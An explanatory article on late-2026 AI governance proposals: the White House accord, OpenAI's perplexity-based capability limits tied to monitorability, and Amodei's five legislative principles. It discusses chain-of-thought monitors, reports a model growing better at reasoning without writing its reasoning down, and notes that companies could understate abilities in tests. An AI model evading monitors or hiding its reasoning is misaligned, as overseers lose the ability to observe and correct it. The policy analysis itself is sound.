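Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These terms concern how companies supervise themselves and do not identify an ability that no model should have.

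The accord may still lead to a common threshold. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as noting that the companies agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and best practices. Altman thought discussing a shared measure of capability could serve that aim. Amodei also welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

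### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI proposed shared limits in two stages, starting on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as proposing limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". He expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring could improve.

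Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two broader principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, because they worry that people might be unable to control a system they could not understand, even if it was perfectly aligned. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

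The limit relative to people differs from anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose High and Critical thresholds describe particular dangers, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. The new limit would apply to a system because of its overall intelligence, even if nobody had found a specific way for it to cause harm. That makes it closer to a red line, except that OpenAI would let it rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow".

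Human capabilities are a difficult baseline because, if they include what people can do with AI tools, each new model makes people more capable and so raises the limit for the next one. OpenAI avoided this problem in biology by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. It could avoid it here by counting only what people can do unaided, but the proposal does not specify whether AI tools count. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

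OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards at High and Critical, so the requirement to demonstrate them is more familiar. For the first shared threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing. One milestone Pachocki has in mind is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because the UK AI Security Institute had found that Astra was getting better at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

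OpenAI does not say who would enforce these limits. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's leaders were more definite about enforcement in 2023, when *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, suggested an international authority that could inspect and restrict projects above a capability threshold. It also said that stopping superintelligence might require something like global surveillance. By November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, but it no longer proposed a body to inspect projects.

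### How perplexity works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn by predicting the next one. Perplexity measures how well they predict text they have not seen. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model's uncertainty is on average about the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

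The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores OpenAI disclosed. The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
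| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More new abilities, but OpenAI does not know which |

The last row gives the best argument for the measure. OpenAI's biological thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has already thought of and written a test for. A limit on perplexity could make developers stop and examine a model before an unexpected ability appeared. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model is not yet ready for a realistic test of uplift.

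### Why scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can reverse a ranking of their models by score per token. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average score of 0.80 per token, where lower is better, for a total of 200. Another company's model splits the same passage into 200 tokens and averages 0.96, for a total of 192. The second model predicted the passage better but has the worse score per token. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage would remove the effect of tokenization.

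That correction would not deal with the choice of test text. A model trained mostly on computer code will score well on code and less well on novels, and each company uses its own test set. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the companies' scores directly comparable. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A limit would also give companies a reason to understate their models' abilities, for example by testing on text that is unusually hard to predict. An independent body would need its own secret test set and access to each company's models before release.

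Even a perfectly comparable score would miss much of the danger. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Between those two releases, OpenAI started to treat its models as High in biology. The models that led to OpenAI's first biological designations would therefore not have triggered a shared limit set a little beyond GPT-4's score.

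The score was more informative about what came next, as it began to improve again with GPT-5.3, the generation that included OpenAI's first High designation for cyberattacks. This is only one company's experience, and according to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that OpenAI's way of measuring the scores may have distorted the graph's shape. Perplexity could be a useful extra warning sign, but it would be a poor replacement for tests of particular dangers. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

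### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In June 2026, Amodei had already proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). The power would cover only risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers.

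In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published hours before OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release |
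| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed organisations, with power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's |
| Speed limit | An initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors |
| Pacing | Power to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety and security |

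Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the waiting period would not apply to safety work and that a qualified agency could extend it. The limit would temporarily restrict how a company uses a model. The company could have the model and even sell it, but not use it for the restricted research. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, much shorter than the period he wants in law.

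The pacing principle most closely resembles the 2025 thresholds. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as proposing "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve correspondingly. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. The qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest values for them.

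Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that officials would need clear procedures for blocking a model. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts that it would have enough force. A reluctant company could produce a risk assessment that met the legal requirements and revealed little, so a great deal depends on who audits it and who decides whether it is good enough. That worry applies more to the paperwork than to the power to block a model, which would matter even if the paperwork was bad. But an agency with that power would still need staff who could test the model themselves.

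Other critics want to ban a capability outright, whatever safeguards a company has. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. His proposed law would let a company continue once its protections were good enough.

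### Whether the proposals build on the 2025 thresholds

The proposals keep the basic structure of the company frameworks but change most of the details.

| | Determinations of 2025 | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Help for people with basic training to make weapons | General capability, measured by perplexity and other tests | Levels that an agency would choose |
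| Who decides | The developer | Not specified | A government agency, using its own or licensed tests |
| Consequence | The developer's own safeguards | No further progress without sufficient safeguards | Officials could block training or deployment |

OpenAI's proposal replaces more of the old content. It does not mention High, Critical or any earlier designation. Its first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor a model, which has little bearing on whether the model can help a novice, so a company could meet that standard and still need biological safeguards. The two systems could work together, with perplexity prompting a general review and the existing thresholds covering known dangers.

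Amodei's proposal is easier to see as an extension of the 2025 approach. It keeps biology and cyberattacks as subjects for testing and gives the decision to someone other than the developer. An agency could start from the wording of CB-1 or High, but the five principles don't give those thresholds priority over a new one.

Neither proposal has an explicit rule for a model whose test results are inconclusive. Amodei's agency could block such a model, but his proposal would not require it to, even if the developer could not show that the model was below the threshold. A perplexity score would make it clearer whether a model had crossed a line, but not whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted in 2025 before settling that question, and a shared standard would need to require companies that would rather wait for proof to do the same.
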